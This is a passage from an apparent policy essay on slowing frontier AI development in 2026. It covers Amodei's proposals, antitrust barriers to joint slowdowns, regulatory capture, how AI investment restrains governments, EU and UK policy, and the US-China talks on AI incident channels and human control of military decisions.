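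OpenAI's proposal and Hassabis's endorsement were only statements. Anthropic did delay, but it could reverse that decision, and none of these steps bound a competitor. The companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

Amodei wants Congress to supply what the companies have not. He proposes that:

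- companies assess the risks before they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it
- government agencies or approved outsiders test and audit models
- evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access
- companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation
- the authorities can stop training or release if a model's safeguards do not match its capabilities

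Such a law would apply to companies that did not want to slow down. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a selfish company could support the law, because it would no longer fear that a rival would keep racing.

### Whether a joint slowdown is legal

Until Congress acts, companies that want to slow down together have to consider US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever their effect, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Askell and colleagues note that competition can be a collective action problem for companies. A price war hurts all of them, but the law protects it because customers benefit.

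Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely on the public replies to Amodei and also cite the July statement. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

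They do not object if a company slows down by itself. They also do not dismiss the danger, since their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between companies control its safety. His worry about who writes the rules is reasonable. But the claim that an unlawful agreement already existed seems weak if it rests mainly on the public replies, because the replies did not specify how much anyone would slow down, or when.

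A more detailed agreement would be more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. An article on the legal website Lawfare explains that the antitrust risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires. There is little concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because an antitrust case of this kind rests mainly on an agreement between companies. The risk is greater if companies bind themselves in advance.

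Firmer promises could help companies trust each other, but they also look more like an illegal agreement. The pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each company watches its rival and responds without any agreement, may be legally safer. But it works only if companies can see each other's progress, and competitors who exchange confidential information about their plans can also attract antitrust scrutiny.

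Cooperation on safety is easier to defend than a joint limit on the pace of AI progress. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree to maintain safety standards and still compete in research and development. A joint limit on pace restricts competition in research itself, so it goes further than they recommended in 2019. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American competition lawyers worry that even a slowdown for the sake of safety could be unlawful.

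The government could reduce this uncertainty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that antitrust policy can make room for safety cooperation without giving up its main principles. Congress could create a safe harbour, an exemption for cooperation that meets set conditions. Lawfare adds that even without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Amodei likewise asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. By November, lawyers were offering companies practical advice, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

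Antitrust law is an obstacle to binding agreements, but it does not explain why companies do not slow down individually. It would not stop OpenAI or Google from copying Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### Who would benefit from the rules

A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, but critics object that it would also protect the companies asking for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He argues that a large company with one family of models can easily afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these costs would be a much heavier burden on the many smaller businesses that adapt models for their own use.

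Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's objection. A business that customises a small model should not need an embedded evaluator. But safety advocates have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting these models would leave a gap in safety, but covering them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

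The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, the organisation Amodei gives as an example, received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

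These ties weaken Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, although they do not show that any evaluation was wrong. Bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while a company that pays its own evaluator can choose another one next time. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Having a public body appoint and pay evaluators would meet much of this objection.

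Different parts of Amodei's plan would also burden different companies. Audits would be hardest on new companies with little money, while a compulsory wait after each major advance would be hardest on the leader and give others time to catch up. An established company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to want that wait. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had followed every rule, whereas a company looking for protection might be expected to ask for immunity in return for accepting the rules.

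A company can want both safety and protection from new competitors, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Congress could adopt the waiting period and reject rules that mainly keep out newcomers. It could also pay for small developers' audits.

Other critics think the plan does too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the US to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. So even if American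 companies came to trust each other, they could still disagree about how far to slow down if Chinese developers did not join them.

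## How investment and growth hopes hold governments back

Congress could pass a law slowing down all American AI developers, so that none would have to trust the others to slow down voluntarily. But that would restrain an industry that employs construction workers, pays taxes and has raised the value of many people's savings. Governments without a frontier developer also hesitate to regulate, although they aren't competing to build the most advanced AI. They want AI investment and fear that strict rules would drive it elsewhere.

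The people who gain from AI investment benefit early and know it. A company that builds a data centre hires workers this year, and local politicians can publicly take credit. The company and its suppliers also know roughly what a new rule would cost them. The harm that the rule might prevent is uncertain, may be years away and would mostly fall on people who don't know they are exposed to it. If the rule does prevent an accident, politicians have no visible event to show that it worked.

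Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and would spare 340 million people an average expected loss of $50. The total benefit of $17 billion would exceed the total cost of $10 billion. Each company would still have reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $50. Campaigning for safety is a public good too, so the people who would gain from the rule have a collective action problem of their own.

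Most of those who could prevent the harm would not suffer from it, which Saeri and colleagues call a form of moral hazard.

Investment also makes it harder for a government to change its policy. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, observed about half a century ago that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to control once the harm is clear. Just Security applies his dilemma to AI and notes that no major jurisdiction has imposed a ban, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because research might move elsewhere. A late change of policy would do more economic damage as more people's jobs, loans and pensions come to depend on AI growth.

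### How much depends on the boom

In October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital spending for the year to total $720 to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Fitzgerald (2026) adds in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this money goes into AI, but the figures also exclude data centres that the companies lease from others.

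Some of the revenue is arriving. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48 per cent. But the companies' spending has outgrown the cash their businesses bring in. Between January and September, the same four companies and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from their operations, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). They have to cover the difference by drawing on reserves, borrowing or selling shares, so the boom increasingly depends on the confidence of lenders and investors.

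It is hard to say how much of American growth comes from AI. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that the first official estimate for the third quarter put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent, with investment in information processing equipment up 37.4 per cent. The investment figure alone doesn't show how much AI added to growth, because gross domestic product counts only what a country produces. A server from Taiwan adds to American investment, but statisticians then subtract the same amount as an import.

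James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, shows the effect of not subtracting imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), combines software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and accounts for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their result for the first quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter.

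| Estimate for the US | Period | Imports subtracted | AI's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightley, all technology investment | Year to second quarter 2026 | No | 50.2% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to second quarter 2026 | No | 44% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter 2026 | Yes | 0.73 of 2.1 points, or 35% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter 2026 | Yes | About zero |

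The rows cover different periods, and all of them include ordinary office computers and software, but the choice of definition affects the figures more than any real change in the economy between spring and autumn. Politicians can therefore truthfully say either that technology investment accounts for half of growth, if they oppose regulation, or that the imports cancel it out, if they favour regulation.

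The last row suggests that a slower AI build-out would reduce US output by less than the headlines imply, because imports would fall too. Data centres and power stations are an exception, because American workers have to build them. The promised productivity gains have also yet to appear in the national figures. Soto and colleagues find that productivity trends have stayed fairly steady in industries with high, medium and low AI exposure, and conclude that the economy is still in a building phase. They add that such gains have often come years after the investment.

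A fall in share prices probably gives governments more reason to worry than a fall in AI spending. In October 2026, 41 companies connected with AI made up 48.68 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to a broad list that includes eight utilities (Bianco, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, 2026). People spend more when their shares rise, and Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics estimates that this adds about half a percentage point to American growth this year. He thinks that if the index lost a fifth of its value, the effect on spending would instead subtract half a point. His colleague Vicky Redwood estimates that a 10 per cent yearly fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1 points off growth (both quoted in CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular*, 2026).

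On these estimates, a crash would do ten times as much damage as a moderate fall in investment. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so a strict law could cause losses as soon as it looked likely to pass, long before it limited any training. But light regulation doesn't protect a government from a crash. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its value, or $500 billion, on one day in October because its results fell short of forecasts. Brown expects data centre construction to slow even without a new law, because he thinks AI companies are very unlikely to earn the roughly $2 trillion by the early 2030s that would justify today's spending.

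Lenders have become involved too. Debt issued for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October 2026, and such borrowing now makes up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent three years earlier. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve report that gives these figures. In the report's survey, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, but that was only 20 of 23 people (Mint, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026). A more solid reason for concern is that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and related borrowers.

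A central bank can conclude that companies should borrow less, but a finance minister may instead want to avoid doing anything that could trigger a market fall. European governments have some of the same worries. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says optimism about AI has supported markets, investment and global growth, while current share prices depend on very ambitious profit expectations.

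### Money for oversight and money for influence

Public spending on AI oversight is tiny compared with private investment in AI. Wilkinson and colleagues put the EU's allocation for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, which is less than the four largest American spenders invest in a day. The £100 million that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute for two years is less than those companies invest in two hours. The US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

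The comparison with capital spending somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a regulator can inspect a data centre without owning one. But it needs staff who understand the models, and companies can pay them more. By the early 2020s, around 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. An agency without the staff to run its own tests has to rely on what the developer reports.

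Lobbying is also cheap for the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbyists, that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier. The estimate covers every subject from advertising to copyright, and it comes from critics of the industry. But $175 million is about two hours of the four companies' capital spending, and delaying an expensive rule by even a month would justify the cost.

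American companies also spend money on elections, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brockman later joined Sam Altman in proposing shared limits on AI, so a donor's political spending doesn't necessarily match his public position.

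### Would strict rules drive companies away?

Governments often justify light regulation by saying that companies would otherwise leave. Suppose a country gains 10 from hosting a developer whose work causes 30 of expected harm worldwide. A strict law would reduce the harm to 20, but with probability *f* the developer would move to a country without such a law. The first country would then lose its gain of 10, and the expected harm would remain 30.

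If the host country suffered all of the harm itself, the law would be worth

(1 − *f*)(10 − 20) − 30*f* = −10 − 20*f*,

compared with 10 − 30, or −20, without a law. The country should pass the law unless the developer is more than 50 per cent likely to leave. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the harm falls on foreigners. The law is then worth 8 − 11*f* to the host, compared with 7 without it, so the host should give up the law if the chance of departure is above 9 per cent. The rest of the world would still benefit from the law as long as the developer might stay.

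These invented numbers show why weak evidence of a threat to leave can be enough to stop a law. The possible loss is local, while most of the protection goes to people who don't vote there. If several countries reason this way about each other, they end up with weaker rules than any of them would choose if they all had to act together. Economists call this regulatory competition.

Regulation may be part of the reason Europe attracts less AI investment than the US, but the EU's AI Act can't have caused most of the gap. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the US, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. The paper came out in February 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Older European data laws and the expectation of stricter ones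 may have contributed to the gap, and the supply of venture capital, which was already much larger in the US, may have too.

China's experience also leaves it unclear how much harsh government treatment holds back an AI industry. The government's campaign against large technology companies destroyed enormous share value, yet China remains second in AI. This may show that an industry can survive such treatment, but China might also have been closer to first without it.

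Ordinary supply problems often held back spending in 2026. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data centre capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. A company that can't get enough computing power anywhere is less free to withhold investment from a country because of its rules.

The risk of losing investment also depends on the type of rule. A limit on training may persuade a developer to train abroad. The AI Act covers any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a company could avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. It might delay releases there or threaten to withdraw its products, and either would annoy voters, but that is a weaker threat than closing an engineering office.

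### The United States

The Trump administration has tried to keep the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The president cannot repeal state laws himself, so in December he issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

California shows that investment can hold a government back, but only up to a point. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety-testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they handle catastrophic risks. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois also passed a law. California has more frontier developers to lose than any other state, so its law is good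 evidence that governments do not simply obey the industry.

The compromise was mostly about what the laws require. California and New York require companies to disclose and report information, which costs little and doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. Neither law would require a company to wait for safety research to catch up.

The federal government's most visible step on AI in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. On the same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

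The accord is roughly what one would expect from a government that wants to reassure voters without frightening investors. It could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find, because rivals would learn something about each other's conduct. It also gives the public a promise to hold the companies to, though a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment.

Some of the companies have asked for more than this. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules three weeks before the signing, according to Reuters, and Amodei's proposals would let the authorities stop training. So a united industry isn't the reason there is no federal law. A national law can also suit a large developer that would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, particularly if it overrides stricter state laws. Legislators can't easily tell how much of the request is about safety, and opponents of regulation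 have no incentive to clarify this.

### Europe and Britain

The EU has relaxed its rules in one area while tightening them in another. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, whose annual revenue is about half a trillion dollars, the maximum would be about $15 billion, many times what the whole digital industry spends on lobbying in Brussels. The threat is serious if the Commission is willing to impose such fines, but it has had the power to do so for only a few months.

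A month before, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. According to The National Law Review, the duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The same package also added a ban on AI-generated intimate images.

One explanation for the different dates is that the earlier duties fall on a few developers, most of them American, while the postponed ones would have burdened thousands of European businesses. A more innocent explanation is that the technical standards companies need to meet the high-risk duties weren't ready. Both are probably true. Europe has protected its own companies before. In 2023, France and Germany pressed for weaker rules on the models underlying AI products because they worried about competitiveness, even though the law was meant to cover American developers too.

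Wilkinson and colleagues describe a broader European retreat from safety towards competitiveness, which they attribute to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and a need for growth. They also say that other countries have not copied the AI Act as many in Brussels had hoped they would. A country that wants data centres from American companies gains little by adopting the EU's rules, and may prefer to reach an arrangement with Washington. They conclude that "the gravitational pull of investment" is stronger than that of comprehensive policy. This describes governments that had no AI law better than it describes the EU, which has kept most of its AI law.

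Britain has not passed a frontier AI law. The government promised AI regulation when it took office, then concentrated on American investment and signed a technology agreement with the US in September 2025. A government update on AI policy in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

Unlike many larger economies, Britain has an institute with the expertise to test frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute, but it relies on companies for access to the models. This arrangement lets ministers say they take the risk seriously without asking companies to build less. It also gives Britain a reason to hesitate over new laws, since a developer that disliked one could reduce the institute's access.

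### Countries that want access first

Kerry and colleagues report that many low- and middle-income countries largely see AI governance as one part of a plan to use AI for development. Slowing AI down is not their main concern. They want computing power, network connections and models that work in their languages, and help paying for them. Africa has a very small share of the world's internet infrastructure for its size and population, and an even smaller share of the world's investment in AI companies.

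A country that trains no frontier models has no frontier development to give up, so under a treaty on restraint it would mainly have to accept later or more expensive access to systems built elsewhere. If an AI model could help a clinic that has no doctor, a five-year delay would leave the clinic's patients without that help for five years. It would be unfair to call the country's reluctance to accept such losses indifference to safety. Jones's finding that poorer people may rationally accept more risk for growth also supports this reluctance, provided that the growth reaches them.

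Competition between the US and China strengthens developing countries' bargaining position, because companies want new customers and the two governments want influence. Each government has supported the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, partly because developing countries liked their contents. But the competition makes it harder for either government to attach safety conditions to its technology. If the US insisted on inspections before allowing the sale of advanced chips, China could offer a cheaper package without them.

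Offering countries access to AI could also help secure an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to make weapons with it. Just Security's article proposes a similar body for AI but acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while dangerous uses of AI may be neither. Rich countries and their companies would also have to provide something valuable, because a developing country would have little reason to sign if they offered only warnings.

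### Why worried voters have changed so little

Voters in rich countries tend to be more cautious about AI than their governments. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. A more recent Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults found that 64 per cent of Americans want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or want none at all. Both institutes campaign for stricter rules, which is a reason to check how they worded their questions, but Quinnipiac University's poll on guardrails pointed in the same direction.

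Biased wording can't easily explain majorities this large, but they may still be weaker than they look. Respondents can favour a slowdown in general without giving anything up, and someone who wants "guardrails" may have in mind anything from age limits on chatbots to a ban on training. People might answer differently if the question mentioned their retirement savings. Allison Schrager, an economist at the free-market Manhattan Institute, told CBS News that the economy is "leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich", so that slower AI would mean slower growth.

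For a long time, few people chose a candidate because of AI, so politicians could ignore majority opinion on it without losing many votes. That had begun to change by November 2026. Schroeder describes public concern about AI as a central issue in the midterm elections, which the Democrats won decisively. It will not be clear whether this leads to a law until the new Congress meets, at the earliest, and the president can veto any bill it passes.

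The results will probably affect data centres first. Economists expect them to become slower and more expensive to build, but they expect construction to continue because companies can finish projects that already have permits. Residents who are angry about their electricity bills can vote against the local official who approved a nearby data centre, but voters who worry about losing control of AI have no such official to blame. Public opposition may therefore slow frontier AI by making computing power scarce. That would give developers somewhat more time, but nothing would require them to spend it on safety, and some would build in countries without such opposition.

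## What the United States and China agreed and refused in 2026

Slowing down a Chinese developer would take an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, because American voters who turn against AI cannot do it themselves. The two governments had unusually good opportunities to reach one in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. If rivalry makes restraint irrational, we would expect them to have agreed to nothing that would weaken either side's position. If the two countries mainly lack trust, we would expect small promises followed by larger ones.

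The two countries could already build on an understanding about nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Peru in November 2024, though accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes a narrower agreement that people must decide whether to use them. Under the narrower version, an AI system could still scan satellite data for signs of an attack, and a false alarm could lead a president to launch.

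Little came of this for more than a year. Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

### Alarm over Mythos

American officials became more interested in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, the Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills. People in industry and government believed it could break into government databases, banks and health systems. The US Treasury began working with the country's 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software.

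Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also saw the model as an advantage. According to the Miami Herald, he said in April that Mythos would keep America ahead of China in AI, but put the lead at only three to six months. That month, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving them. Distilling means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

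By May, officials were quietly discussing whether to revive the idea of an emergency channel for AI. This did not mean that Washington wanted joint rules, since a government can want a way to call its rival in an emergency while still competing to win. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race.

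### Beijing, May

During Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think they would be having these discussions if China were leading. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world.

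Bessent may have been addressing Americans who opposed any talks, but his remark was unlikely to reassure Beijing. Chinese officials had suspected since the Geneva talks that American safety proposals were meant to preserve an American lead, and he had now said that the lead was the reason for talking.

Both governments later treated AI as an area where their leaders had made some progress. In July, China's Foreign Ministry said it was ready to work with the US to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI (李, 2026, *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识*). But the AI results announced at the leaders' next meeting included no shared guardrails, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent had said the governments were discussing guardrails in May, but they are not known to have adopted them.

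American policy over the summer was competitive. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That month, the US also stopped foreign citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable 5 for a few weeks.

### Washington, September

The September meeting produced the year's firmest results. The White House published them late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the main points the next day. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) reports that Beijing counted eight areas of agreement in all. On AI and military risk, both governments said they would:

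- hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents
- speed up work on military crisis communications

The White House called the first of these the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* shows that the two governments' descriptions otherwise match closely.

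Neither government said what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. The channel would have to work differently in each case, because a government might report an accident but would be unlikely to announce its own attack. After an attack, the channel would mostly carry accusations and denials, which could still be useful if they helped the victim identify the attacker before retaliating.

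Each leader also gave his own account of the talks. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent people from misusing AI, according to the Chinese readout reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump told reporters that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the US was far ahead of China, and that he meant to stay ahead. His remarks, reported in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, do not make clear whether "they" were Chinese officials or critics at home. If he meant the Chinese, Beijing may have asked in private for limits on development, but the remark is too vague to show this.

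Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than this. The US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept the present order as final. He still expects the dialogue to help each government understand the risks.

### A speech and a chip rule

In a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the third meeting, Bessent described what he wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would go further than an incident channel because it concerns what developers do before anything goes wrong. But this was an American expectation, and Bessent warned his audience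 to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

He also made no commitment to limit AI development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, which draws on a CNBC report. Trump had recently told CBS that he did not oppose guardrails but did not want them to leave the US behind China.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access may allow a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip to rent time on one in a foreign data centre and train its model over the internet. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times (2026) reports.

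The rule makes sense if China will race regardless of what the US does. A developer with less computing power is less likely to overtake its rivals, and Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. But his argument makes it hard for Beijing to tell a safety measure from a competitive one. Chinese officials who already thought safety talks were a trap could now cite a new restriction that came three days before their president was due to discuss AI safety with Trump.

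The model by Roussel and colleagues implies that the rule, by widening the American lead, could reduce the danger from a race but make it harder to persuade China not to race. Washington could also offer to relax the rule in return for Chinese restraint, but neither government is known to have proposed such a deal.

The rule did not ruin the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, the first time he had done this for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Their good personal relations evidently survived the dispute over chips but did not settle it.

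### Shenzhen, November

The two leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Global Times, Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage does not mention weapons or armed forces.

Bessent gave a much more specific account on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the same understanding:

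- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions could have very different effects. Suppose a general approves an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The third version would allow this because a person approved the operation. The first probably would not, because the drones are making military decisions without anyone's involvement. Whether the second would allow it depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action.

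VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since "human control" could easily have covered weapons. But Beijing has not publicly accepted his version, so it could later deny promising more than the general principle.

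TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Even an honest commander might comply only in form, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike can't do much to correct the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

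If Bessent's account is right, the leaders had within two years extended the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to major operations of any kind. That would modestly support the view that small promises lead to larger ones, but less than the announcement suggests, because the new promise is broader but much less clear.

Global Times does not mention a formal round of the new dialogue in Shenzhen or a definition of the incidents the channel would cover. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of that meeting, since the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

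### What they left out

For comparison with the agreements, this table lists measures that the two governments have not adopted. The drawbacks shown follow from what each measure would require, and neither government has published its own list.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risk | Both governments announced them | Officials' time |
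| Warnings about incidents | Both announced a channel but have not said what it covers | Embarrassment, some secrecy |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Knowledge that might also improve a rival's models |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent says the leaders agreed; Beijing speaks only of human control of AI | Some speed in battle |
| Wider Chinese access to US chips | Washington tightened its rules | Part of the American lead |
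| Global rules | Trump opposes them; Beijing has proposed a world AI organisation | Freedom to set national policy |
| Inspection of developers | Neither has announced any | Commercial and military secrets |
| Slower frontier development | Neither has announced any | Revenue, the American lead, China's chance to catch up |

Trump seems to oppose the costly measures. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he also said of AI that "we have to watch it". Not all American politicians share his administration's position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence in the older sense of the word.

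Beijing has been less explicit. It supports global rules more readily than Washington does, but the initiatives it promotes mostly concern cooperation, fair access and help for developing countries. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, says China gives development and safety equal weight, and compares this to fitting brakes before setting out. He is arguing for safer development, not for pausing or even slowing it. Chinese officials have criticised warnings like Amodei's, but in the Chinese statements on the three meetings reported here, China neither offers to slow down nor formally refuses.

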